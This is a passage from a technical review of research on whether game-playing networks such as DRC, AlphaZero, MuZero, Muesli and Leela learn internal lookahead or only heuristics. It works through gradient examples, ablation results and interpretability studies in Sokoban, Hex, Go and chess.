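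Harder levels separate the networks more clearly. Guez and colleagues created a "medium" set from levels that a small DRC, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. After training only on the easier set, the replicated DRC solved 70.4% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 50.0%. Training on medium levels raised DRC(3,3) to 91.5%, while DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, reached 94%, so a network can play well without reusing the same weights at every tick.

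On a "hard" set of 3,332 levels that a stronger DRC had failed to solve, DRC(9,1) solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, including some that DRC(9,1) had missed, but took 10 hours.

### Planning or learned heuristics

Guez and colleagues concluded that their networks had learned an algorithm for approximate planning. Bush and colleagues later pointed out that complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, and Taufeeque and colleagues noted that the 2019 paper did not precisely define internal planning. Its evidence was all behavioural, and researchers did not begin testing DRC's activations with probes and interventions until several years later.

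One behavioural test used more boxes than the network had seen in training. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for the smaller DRC(1,1) and 34 for I2A. Seven boxes allow vastly more positions than four, so the small drop rules out simple memorization, but the network could still be relying on heuristics. A convolution applies the same rule at every square, so a rule about when a box near a wall will get stuck works equally well with four boxes or seven.

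The test with little data has the same problem. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. Those 10,000 levels contain many examples of the same local patterns, and a network could learn general rules from them without representing later moves.

In a side experiment, Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to copy an expert policy, and again the larger one generalized better. They had now used both kinds of training on one architecture and one game, but they compared network sizes and reported how well the networks predicted the expert's actions, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of training leads to lookahead more easily.

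The most suggestive result came from giving trained networks extra time. Guez and colleagues made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running its internal ticks. This raised DRC's solve rate on medium levels by about 5% but did not help the LSTM with flat memory. In the replication, six extra steps gave a 4.7% gain, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps.

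The gain fits the planning explanation, since a planner should improve when it has more time before an irreversible push. But a heuristic that combines information from several parts of the board might also need a few ticks to gather it, because DRC starts each level without having processed the board.

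## 2019–2020: What each training signal tells the network

By 2019, networks trained on search targets and networks trained on reward could both play well, but nobody could tell from their play whether they looked ahead. We can instead use the gradients to work out which moves each training signal makes more likely in a position that calls for lookahead, and what that depends on.

### One position, two gradients

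In an invented position, the only legal moves are two quiet moves and a sacrifice. The sacrifice usually wins if the player finds the right follow-up and usually loses otherwise. The network gives the quiet moves probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, and the sacrifice 0.05. A tree search from the same position makes 15% and 5% of its visits to the quiet moves and 80% to the sacrifice.

A policy network computes a number called a logit for each move. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Raising one move's logit therefore makes that move more likely and the others less likely. Under AlphaZero's cross-entropy loss, the gradient on a move's logit is p(a) − π(a), the network's probability for the move minus the move's share of search visits. In this example, the gradient is (0.45, 0.30, −0.75) for the two quiet moves and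 the sacrifice. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so it lowers the logits of both quiet moves and raises the logit of the sacrifice.

Training on reward has no visit shares to work from. Let Q(a) be the average result of playing move a, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, when the network itself plays the rest of the game. V is the network's average result from the position, the sum of p(a)Q(a) over its moves. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected policy gradient on each logit as

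p(a) · (Q(a) − V)

multiplied by a factor for how often play reaches the position. Training follows this gradient upwards, so a positive number makes the move more likely.

Suppose each quiet move is worth 0.5. If the network can follow up the sacrifice, so Q is 0.95, then V is 0.5225 and the push on the sacrifice is 0.05 × 0.4275, or about +0.021. If it can't, and Q is 0.30, then V is 0.49 and the push is 0.05 × (−0.19), or about −0.010.

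| | Quiet move 1 | Quiet move 2 | Sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Share of search visits | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Push from the search target | −0.45 | −0.30 | +0.75 |
| Push from reward, with follow-up | −0.014 | −0.008 | +0.021 |
| Push from reward, without follow-up | +0.006 | +0.004 | −0.010 |

Training on this search target makes the sacrifice more likely whether or not the network could have finished the attack by itself. Training on reward does so only if the network already plays the follow-up often enough. If the network finds the follow-up in a share f of its games, the sacrifice is worth 0.30 + 0.65f, which exceeds 0.5 when f is above about 31%. Below that, the quiet moves give this network better results, so training on reward makes the sacrifice rarer.

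The gradients from search targets and from reward belong to different losses, so a 35-fold difference in their sizes doesn't show that a network learns 35 times faster from search targets. Scoring a win as 10 instead of 1 would make every reward gradient ten times larger without adding information, and researchers choose a learning rate for each method separately.

The reward figures are averages, but training uses sampled games. With the follow-up in place, the network still plays the sacrifice in only one game out of 20. If every game ends in a win or a loss, winning after the sacrifice pushes the sacrifice's logit by +0.45 and losing pushes it by −0.50. In the other 19 games, the logit is pushed up by about 0.02 if the quiet move loses and down by about 0.02 if it wins. The standard deviation of a single push is about 0.10, five times the average, so it takes roughly 90 games from this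 position before the average is two standard errors above zero. Search targets are noisy too (AlphaZero adds some of the noise on purpose), but a single search evaluates all three moves.

### Rare moves

Only the reward gradient is multiplied by p(a). If the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, the push from reward would shrink about tenfold, to 0.002, even with the follow-up in place. The push from the search target would rise slightly, to about 0.80, provided the search still found the move.

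Mei and colleagues worked out what this factor does to training in the simplest possible setting, with one decision, a fixed reward for each action and exact gradients instead of samples. Policy gradient always reaches the best action in the end. After t updates, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. That comes to 400/t if c is 0.05 and 40,000/t if c is 0.005. (These are upper limits, and training may go faster.)

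One of their examples has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly when the actions start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, respectively. It behaves quite differently when the first two probabilities are swapped, because the formula then gives the second-best action more than four times the push of the best one. The second-best action therefore grows first, and once it dominates, V is near 0.9 and the best action has an advantage of only 0.1. The example doesn't involve lookahead, but a decent heuristic could act like the second-best action. Reward would then strengthen the heuristic first and leave little to gain from replacing it.

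The effect of rarity also compounds over successive moves. Suppose the network finds the follow-up 10% of the time. The sacrifice is then worth 0.365, and reward pushes it down by about 0.006. At the next position, reward pushes the follow-up up by 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.365), or about 0.06, but the network reaches that position in only 5% of its games, so the push averages about 0.003 over all games. Training on reward therefore makes the follow-up more likely but the sacrifice less likely, and the network gets less and less practice at the follow-up.

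This picture is too pessimistic in one respect, because a neural network uses the same weights for every position, whereas Mei and colleagues give each position its own logits. The network may learn the follow-up from games where the same attack arises without a sacrifice. Once it has, training makes the sacrifice more likely. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several moves, also helps keep rare moves in play. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, though to a policy that stays somewhat random.

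### Visit counts as policy improvement

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that visit counts approximate the solution to an optimization problem, and that reward-trained methods solve problems of the same kind. This helps explain why a network should copy visit counts, which can look like a by-product of how the search program divides its time.

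Let K be the number of legal moves, n(a) the visits to move a, N the total number of visits, p(a) the network's prior and q(a) the average evaluation of a in the search. To avoid dividing by zero, Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move, so the visit share is

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N)

AlphaZero's rule sends each simulation to the move with the highest q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)). With λ = c√N / (K + N), the same score becomes

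q(a) + λ · p(a) / π̂(a)

Now set the search aside and look for the probability distribution y over the moves that maximizes

J(y) = Σ q(a) y(a) − λ Σ p(a) log( p(a) / y(a) )

The first sum is the average evaluation of a move drawn from y. The second is the regularization penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the network's own probabilities. The derivative of J with respect to y(a) is q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a), which is the selection score with y in place of the visit share. Each simulation therefore goes to the move where extra probability would increase J fastest.

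At the maximum of J, the derivative has the same value α for every move, since otherwise shifting probability from one move to another would increase J. Solving for y gives

ȳ(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a))

where α takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. A move whose score is above α has a visit share below ȳ(a). The move with the highest score is never one that the search has visited too much, so the visit shares keep moving toward ȳ. If the evaluations and λ stayed fixed, no move's share could differ from ȳ by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), which is less than two percentage points for three moves and 100 simulations. In a real search both change as the tree grows, and the visit shares follow a solution that moves.

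In the invented position, with c = 1 and 100 simulations, λ is about 0.097. If the search evaluates the sacrifice at 0.95 and the quiet moves at 0.5, the formula gives the sacrifice 80% and the quiet moves 13% and 7%, close to the visit shares in the table. If the search evaluates the sacrifice at 0.30, the formula gives it less than 2%. The network currently gives it 5%, so training on this target would lower that probability, as training on reward did.

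Both routes therefore update the policy in much the same way, by shifting probability toward moves with higher estimated values. Grill and colleagues point out that taking a single gradient step toward the solution of such a problem, instead of solving it, gives a regularized policy gradient. Methods without search can also train a network to copy a target. MPO, a model-free method, estimates action values from play, solves a similar problem for an improved policy, and trains the network to match it.

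### Where the action values come from

The routes estimate the value of a move differently. With reward, the estimate for the sacrifice comes from games in which the network has to play the follow-up itself, so the estimate is 0.30 for a network that can't.

A tree search applies its selection rule at every position in the tree, including the one after the sacrifice. When a simulation tries the follow-up and gets a good evaluation, later simulations go there more often, and the average for the sacrifice climbs toward 0.95. Grill and colleagues describe this as running policy improvement throughout the tree. The search evaluates the sacrifice assuming better follow-up moves than the network would choose alone, so the two signals can push the same network in opposite directions.

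However, the evaluations inside AlphaZero's tree come from its value output, which learns from the results of games. If the value after the follow-up reflects only the lost piece, the search will favor other moves, and training on its target will make the policy less likely to play the sacrifice. Lines that reach checkmate are an exception, because the rules supply the result. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) state in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

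They also point out that each game provides little data for training value estimates. A game of 150 moves produces 150 visit distributions but only one result, which is noisy. Their variant, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from stored positions instead of the opening, which makes the games shorter and produces more independent results. It learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go. This fits the idea that learning values is a bottleneck, although the stored positions also gave the program more varied positions to learn from.

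Early in training, the value output is close to random, so visit shares presumably carry little useful information except near the end of a game, where the search can reach real results.

The targets also get worse when the search uses few simulations. After finding a strong line, the search may need many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it. Grill and colleagues tested this in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution ȳ. At five simulations per move, using ȳ as the training target accounted for most of the improvement, while at 50 simulations changing the target made no noticeable difference.

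The same paper includes a small comparison of MuZero with PPO, a widely used reward-trained method, on four simulated walking and running tasks. When both learned from camera images, MuZero scored between 533 and 959, and PPO between 71 and 357. When PPO received the exact state of the simulated body instead of images, it reached 937 on one task, close to MuZero's 959. PPO also had a lighter network and no search, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training target.

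### Why search targets might give an easier path

Search targets might ease Hubinger and colleagues' worry about partly developed searches, because training on these targets can reinforce part of a search before that part helps the network win.

A network with partly developed lookahead might represent enough of the attack after a sacrifice to raise the sacrifice's probability from 5% to 15%, but still be unable to play the follow-up. With search targets, this change lowers the cross-entropy loss in the position from 2.53 to 1.67, where the minimum is 0.61. Gradient descent therefore keeps the change and builds on it, even though the network's most probable move is still a quiet one. With reward alone, the same change lowers the network's average result from 0.49 to 0.47, so training works against the change.

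The search's answer depends on a single reply in some positions and on three or four moves in others. A network that represents one reply can match the target in the first group better than a network without lookahead, and each further step of lookahead helps with more positions. The target also changes during training. The penalty in J ties it to the network's current probabilities, and once the network has improved, the next search starts from better priors and evaluations and can look further ahead. The target therefore stays a little ahead of the network, although a change from 5% to 80% is large for a single move.

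When a network trains on reward alone, its value output learns to rate earlier and earlier positions, working backwards from the mating move to the sacrifice. The order matters more than it does with search targets, because the network has to learn the follow-up before reward will reinforce the sacrifice, whereas a good search can teach both from the start. None of these papers measured whether a network took such steps toward lookahead.

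### What sampled play can miss

Sandmann and colleagues make a separate argument about which lines of play enter the training data, comparing Leela with language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems in a chain of written steps. For each problem, the language model samples several complete chains, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every chain fails, they all get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce, so the model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. A tree search can do better because it passes evaluations back from later positions and can move its visits to a line that the network considered unlikely.

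Suppose a win takes three unlikely moves in a row, with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 10%, and the opponent's replies are forced. The network will play the whole line in one game out of 2,000 on average, and there is about a 61% chance that it won't play it in 1,000 games. The network still learns from those games, but it learns that the first move loses.

The tree's advantage here depends on the value output. While all evaluations are equal, AlphaZero's rule visits moves roughly in proportion to their priors, so a line of three such moves also needs about 2,000 simulations before its first visit, and AlphaZero runs only 800. If the value output already favours the attack after the second move, the search needs only about 200 simulations to reach that position, and later simulations will follow the good evaluation. A simulation also takes far less compute than a game, since it runs the network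 at most once. A tree search can therefore correct a poor prior, but only if the evaluation improves along the way or there are enough simulations to reach the end of the line.

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's training search corrects the network in puzzles where its last layers reject the right move. On average, the search puts 93% of its visits on that move. They add that these positions most likely never occurred in training. The network can learn from search only in positions that self-play reaches. Trudeau and Bowling identify this as a weakness of AlphaZero, which starts every game from the opening position and samples its moves at random only in the first part of the game.

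### Does a built-in search remove the need for a learned one?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hard-coded search makes a learned one less useful. The case for this is clearest in a system where the network supplies only the objective and a fixed program does all the optimizing.

They also have a toy model of when internal search pays. Training supplies a total amount of optimization P, which it must spread over N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) on building a network that performs an amount x of optimization for itself in every situation. Each situation then gets

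(P − f(x)) / N + x

More internal search is worthwhile as long as an extra unit of x requires less than N units of training. Chess has an enormous number of situations, so under this model, internal search is worthwhile there. Adding a fixed amount for a hard-coded search does not change the best x. The conclusion that a hard-coded search reduces the need for a learned one follows only if we also assume that the two searches overlap, so that the network gains nothing by finding a move the program would find anyway.

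That assumption is reasonable if training judges the system by the moves it finally plays. But AlphaZero's policy output has to predict the search's visit shares, so it gets no credit for a sacrifice that the search would have found later. A stronger search increases the pressure. If it put 95% of its visits on the sacrifice instead of 80%, the push on that move's logit would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. The value output is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' case because it supplies evaluations to a program that does the searching. But it has to predict the results of games in which the search chooses the moves, so anticipating what the search will find would help it too.

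Limits on computation also give the argument some support. A network with 15 layers can't repeat the work of 800 network evaluations in one pass, so it may be unable to reproduce part of the target. Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results and keep working on them. The reward-trained DRC can do this, unlike Leela's network. Architecture may therefore favour lookahead in the DRC, even if the training signal favours it in Leela's network, which learns from search targets.

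### The target grades the move, not the computation

The gradient on the sacrifice's logit is −0.75 whether the network assigned the move 5% using weak lookahead or a rule about exposed kings. Backpropagation then adjusts whichever weights can raise that logit. Strengthening the rule, memorizing the position, and improving the lookahead all lower the loss. The same holds for training on reward, so neither signal specifically requires lookahead.

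The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably calculates little in that second and relies on heuristics built up over years of explicit calculation. A network trained on search targets could similarly have heuristics shaped by millions of searches but do no search itself. All the arguments that search targets make look-ahead easier to learn are also reasons to expect these heuristics to improve quickly, because a target that grades every move and corrects the network's priors is as useful for learning patterns as for learning to look ahead.

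Training on a wide range of positions might eventually favour lookahead. A pattern that covers many positions is easy to learn, and gradient descent will probably find it early. Once the network's probabilities match the visit shares in those positions, p(a) − π(a) is zero there, and the remaining gradient comes from positions where the patterns give the wrong answer. Many of those will be tactical positions like the invented one, where a small detail decides whether the sacrifice works. With sampled reward, the average update also shrinks as play improves, but chance variation in wins and losses keeps moving the weights even when the policy is already right.

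Gradient descent may still not arrive at lookahead from the remaining errors, because it can keep adding narrower patterns as long as the network has room. In supervised experiments since 2024, some networks trained on the answers to search problems failed to learn a search that works on larger problems.

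## 2020–2023: What networks take over from the search that trains them

AlphaZero's tree search produces the policy's training targets and picks the moves, both in self-play and against opponents. The program's playing strength doesn't show how much each of these uses contributes, or how much of the benefit stays in the network without the search.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the jobs that search does in MuZero by switching it off for some and leaving it on for others. DeepMind had introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which described model-free methods as far behind in games that require precise lookahead, such as chess and Go.

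MuZero's learned model has three parts. An encoder turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state, and the tree search uses these predictions. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, so a hidden state need not resemble the real board. When MuZero plays without search, it chooses a move using only the encoder and the policy output.

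### Five versions of MuZero

The versions differ in where they use the full tree search. Versions that don't use it for training targets compute the targets with a search that looks one move ahead and then relies on the value output. Versions that don't use it to pick moves sample them from the policy output.

| Version | Training targets | Moves during training | Moves at test time | Median score |
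| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-Step | one move ahead | network | network | 46.7 |
| Learn | full search | network | network | 68.5 |
| Data | one move ahead | full search | network | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | full search | full search | network | 90.3 |
| Learn+Data+Eval | full search | full search | full search | 100 |

The last version is ordinary MuZero. The scores are medians over eight tasks: two Atari games, a toy version of Pac-Man, three simulated bodies to control, Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go. Each task is scaled so that an untrained network scores 0 and ordinary MuZero scores 100. One-Step is as close to model-free as Hamrick and colleagues could make it. It still trains a model, but only to predict one step ahead, while the other versions train theirs to predict five.

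Using the search for targets raised the median by about 22 points over One-Step, and using it only to pick training moves raised it by 20. Doing both raised it by almost 44, close to the sum of the separate gains. Searching at test time added the last 10 points. On a typical task, then, the trained network keeps most of the search's benefit when it plays without searching.

### Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go

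Sokoban and Go are the two tasks that most obviously call for lookahead, and here the median is a poor guide. The search ran 25 simulations per move in Sokoban and 150 in Go, where the opponent was Pachi with 10,000 simulations per move. Converted from the normalized scores, the results were:

| Version | Sokoban levels solved | Go games won against Pachi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 0% | 25% |
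| Learn | 67% | 35% |
| Learn+Data | 85% | 40% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | 97% | 72% |

In Sokoban, the training target determined whether the network learned the game at all. The Data version used tree search to pick its moves throughout training, but the median run still solved no levels. The search relies on the network's policy and values, so it gets little useful guidance if the network learns nothing from one-move targets. The failure is specific to this set-up, since Guez and colleagues had successfully trained DRC on Sokoban with reward alone.

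The last two rows compare identically trained agents with and without search at test time. In Sokoban, the network alone, whose encoder has about ten convolutional layers and no recurrence, solved 85% of levels. Search added 12 percentage points. In Go, the network alone won 40% of games, and search added 32 points. Both differences are larger than the variation between runs (the ten Go networks won between 34% and 44% without search). So the Go network fell much further short of its teacher than the Sokoban network did, even on a small board.

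Hamrick and colleagues measured scores but did not examine activations, so the Sokoban network's 85% could come from internal lookahead, heuristics shaped by 25-simulation searches, or both.

One of their side experiments does rule out a simple form of internal search. At test time, they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move without using the policy and picks the one with the best value. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations evaluate the position after each action. The agent played far worse this way than by following its policy output, even when the real game supplied the next positions. If the policy output worked by applying the value output to each next position, it would have played equally badly. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the values are least accurate after moves to which the policy gives low probability, because the network seldom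 encounters those positions. Grupen and colleagues later found the same kind of mismatch between policy and value in tic-tac-toe.

### How far ahead the teacher has to look

Hamrick and colleagues tested how much the depth of a search matters to a network that learns by copying it. They limited the search tree to one, two, three or five moves, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. The search produced the targets and picked the moves during training, but they scored the network without search.

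Search depth made little difference on most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, a two-move tree was enough for what the paper calls reasonable performance, though deeper trees were still better in both games. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.59 over 50 Sokoban runs and 0.96 over 25 Go runs, where 1 would mean that every increase in depth came with a higher score. In the toy Pac-Man it was −0.88, so deeper trees made that agent worse.

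A two-move search can teach long-range play because it ends in the value output, which estimates the reward still to come after the second move. In Sokoban, the value output is trained to predict the next ten rewards plus the search's evaluation of the position after them. A consequence 30 moves away can therefore influence the policy after many rounds of training, much as reward comes to influence an early push in DRC. At least in Sokoban, the network mostly learns by repeatedly copying short corrections to its own judgement, so "copying a deep search" is a misleading description.

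In a second experiment, Hamrick and colleagues tested whether it helps to apply AlphaZero's selection rule at every position in the tree, as the search did to find the follow-up to the invented sacrifice. They applied the rule only down to a certain depth and sampled moves from the network's policy below that. At a depth of one, the search compares first moves but then plays on as the network would, so it evaluates a sacrifice by the network's own follow-up, as training on reward alone does.

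Depth made no measurable difference in Sokoban, where its correlation with score was −0.02. Greater depth seemed to help in Go, where the correlation was 0.52, but with only 25 runs this falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hamrick and colleagues note that Anthony and colleagues saw the same effect in Hex. Finding better follow-up moves may therefore matter in two-player games with long tactical lines, while in Sokoban search targets seem to help mostly because they are less noisy than the results of single games.

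The number of simulations mattered more than the search depth. Up to a point, more simulations during training gave stronger networks on every task, with a correlation of 0.87 in Sokoban. The Go agent failed to learn with few simulations. Past that point, extra simulations made the network worse on many tasks. Searching in a learned model accumulates the model's errors, so a larger search doesn't always give better training targets.

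### Muesli: a target without a deep search

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, removed deep search from training altogether. Their agent keeps a learned model like MuZero's but uses it to look only one move ahead. For each move a it estimates

q(a) = r(a) + γ · v(a)

where r(a) is the predicted reward, v(a) is the predicted value of the next position and γ discounts later rewards. Subtracting the value of the current position gives the move's advantage, adv(a), which the method rescales to a standard size. The training target is then

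π_target(a) = π_prior(a) · exp(clip(adv(a), −1, 1)) / z

Here π_prior is an earlier version of the policy, the clip function limits advantages to between −1 and 1, and z makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy trains on this target and on an ordinary policy gradient at the same time.

The clipping keeps each target close to the existing policy. In the invented position, the network gives the sacrifice 5%. Muesli's target for it can reach at most about 28%, compared with 80% from the tree search, and only if the sacrifice has the highest allowed advantage and both quiet moves have the lowest. Muesli also estimates the sacrifice's value from the moves its own policy would play next, as training on reward does.

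On 57 Atari games, Muesli nearly matched MuZero with similar networks and the same amount of play. Its median score was 1,041% of a human player's, compared with 1,047% for MuZero. With a smaller network, Muesli beat a version that used tree search both to act and to learn. Limiting the depth of that version's search improved its performance, which suggests that the small model was too inaccurate for deep search.

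In 9-by-9 Go, Muesli trained by self-play and, without searching at test time, won about 75% of its games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. Hessel and colleagues believed it was the first system to do this without deep search. A MuZero-style agent that ran 150 simulations per move did better. Adding tree search to the trained Muesli agent at test time closed part of the gap. The rest may reflect what deep search contributes during training, but Muesli's model may also have been less suited to deep search because it had never been used for it.

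Muesli's 75% is well above the 40% that Hamrick and colleagues' network scored without search against the same opponent. Muesli's result shows that a network can play decent small-board Go without having copied a deep search. The networks and the amounts of training differ, so the comparison doesn't show that Muesli is the better training method.

However, Muesli trains on more than reward. Its model must predict rewards, values and policies five moves ahead from a hidden layer of the policy network, and the prediction errors also train that layer. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict only one move ahead, the Atari scores fell, even though the policy update uses only one move of lookahead. The scores fell further when the model no longer had to predict policies. Learning to predict the consequences of several moves therefore improved the network by itself. This training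 might encourage internal lookahead more directly than search targets or reward do, but the experiments measured only scores.

### Bridges in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to find out when a piece of knowledge passes from the search to the network, which scores can't show. They used 21 copies of an AlphaZero agent for 9-by-9 Hex, saved during training.

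They tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other and connects the pieces. Other patterns connect a piece to an edge, or mark "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them.

Lovering and colleagues tested whether the network encoded each pattern by building 2,500 boards for it and training a linear probe on every layer to tell boards with the pattern from boards without it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves the information but destroys the geometry of Hex, and trained the probes again. They counted only accuracy above the control's.

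To test whether the agent could use a pattern, the researchers built 100 positions in which the player wins by completing it and loses otherwise. In the bridge test, both players' pieces already reach their edges, the opponent fills one cell of the bridge, and the player can win only by filling the other. They tested the full search and the policy output separately.

The search began to pass the tests about halfway through training, and the policy output began to pass them later. Performance on the tests also started to improve before performance on the probes, counting a 5% gain over the starting level as the first improvement. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the patterns and the network learns them by training on the search's output. They note that the network could instead have learned the patterns first, through its value output, and the search could have used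 them afterwards.

The order fits the idea that search targets teach the network things it doesn't yet know, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the bridge test the winning reply ends the game, so the search can detect the win as soon as one simulation tries the move, without any concept of a bridge. The search also uses the network's policy and values, and it passed the tests only after half of the training, so the network must have been improving in some relevant way already. The score of the right move rose relative to the other moves well before the agent started choosing it. Lovering and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's knowledge of which cells are neighbours, but that knowledge appeared later. It is also hard to compare a pass rate with a probe's accuracy, because a 5% gain on one doesn't mean the same as a 5% gain on the other.

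They didn't test for causation either. Nobody altered the network's representation of a bridge to see whether it would then miss the winning reply.

A bridge is also a poor test of lookahead. "If the opponent takes one cell, take the other" describes a future exchange, but a network can learn it as a heuristic, a fixed response to a pattern. Networks also learn such patterns from other kinds of training. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used comments on 10,000 Go games to look for terms such as "atari" (a threat to capture) in two policy networks. They found such terms in both, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning.

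The agent's handling of dead cells suggests a limit on what a network can learn from search targets. At the end of training, the agent still filled dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues think this is because wasted moves don't matter once the result is settled. If every move wins, nothing makes the search favor the useful ones, so the network can't learn about dead cells from the search's visit counts.

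### Ladders in Go

Ladders, the long capturing chases that AlphaGo Zero learned late, are a much harder test. ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, seems never to have learned them completely. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, and it later won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Yet according to Lovering and colleagues, its developers' 2019 analysis found that it had only partly mastered ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) also says that the program often mishandled them.

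Part of the difficulty is that the search can read a long ladder only if the network already gives nearly every move in it a high probability, but the network is supposed to learn those moves from the search. A ladder can last up to about 60 moves, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela's forum post about the Go program Leela Zero. Suppose the network gives each correct move in a 60-move ladder a probability of 90%. If the evaluations don't change along the way, the share of simulations that reaches the end is about 0.9 to the power of 60, or 0.18%. ELF OpenGo ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, so about three of them would reach the end. At 95% per move, about 74 would.

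Value estimates can solve this problem, as they did for the sacrifice. The network can first learn to judge ladders that are two or three moves from the end, then slightly longer ones, with the search covering the extra moves each time. This progress may well stop at some ladder length, which would look like partial mastery.

Self-play may not put much pressure on a network to keep learning to read ladders. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, another forum discussion, a Go player writing as moha suggested that ladders pose no threat to a weak network, because its opponent is a copy of itself and can't read them either. This is speculation, but it fits Trudeau and Bowling's point that AlphaZero learns only from the positions its own games reach.

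The designers of KataGo, a later open-source Go program, avoided the problem by giving the network ladder information as part of its input, according to a passage from their paper quoted in the forum thread *A very simple game*. KataGo learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo by the measure in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), but the two programs differed in many other ways, so that gain can't be attributed to the ladder features. Because the network was given ladder information, KataGo's good ladder play is weak evidence of what a network can learn from search.

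Leela Zero is more informative, since its network gets no such help. (It is a Go program that volunteers trained by AlphaGo Zero's method, and is separate from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.) Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) found that individual channels of that total keep an interpretable meaning from layer to layer. The value of the position, for example, appears in checkerboard patterns. The study also identified a very small set of components that causally drive the network's judgement of ladders.

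This goes further than the Hex study because it connects particular parts of the network to its output. It also makes it unlikely that Leela Zero judges ladders by recalling many memorized positions, which would presumably involve many components. The finding doesn't settle whether the components perform lookahead, because ladders have a shortcut. The chase runs along a diagonal, and the result often depends on whether the escaping player already has a stone in its path. A convolutional network can pass that fact back along the diagonal one square per layer. It would then judge most ladders correctly, up to the length its layers can cover, without representing any future moves.

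A position where the shortcut fails would separate the two explanations. For instance, a stone in the ladder's path may be open to capture with a threat, so the ladder still works. A network that follows the sequence move by move should evaluate this position correctly, while one that only checks the diagonal should get it wrong.

### A general procedure or a partial one

The evidence so far suggests that Go networks take over only part of what search does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, assuming that rating differences add up across opponents. But ELF OpenGo often failed at ladders even with search. A network that had learned a general procedure for reading forced sequences should handle ladders, because they offer few choices at each step.

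The same programs share other weaknesses. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attacking program that exploits one found in several Go systems. Without further training, it won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo running 80,000 simulations per move. The rate is low, but ELF OpenGo had beaten top professionals at this setting with a weaker network. The attack also worked against Leela Zero. A weakness common to separately trained networks probably comes from the training method or the architecture. However, the attack was tested on whole programs, so the result doesn't show which computation inside the network went wrong.

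A partial procedure can still include real lookahead. A network might follow a line for several moves and then rely on pattern recognition, which would be enough for most tactics but not for a ladder in Go. Chess has many short forced lines, and Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network represents future moves and that its output depends on those representations.

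## 2024–2026: Lookahead inside Leela Chess Zero's network

Jenner and colleagues studied T82, the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when their work began. It treats each of the 64 squares as one token, much as a language model treats a word or part of a word. Each token starts with the piece on that square, some general facts such as castling rights, and a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. In each of the 15 layers, attention moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step processes each square separately. The chess studies number these layers from 0 to 14.

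T82's policy output scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, information about the rook's later move in the knight sacrifice puzzle should be on h4.

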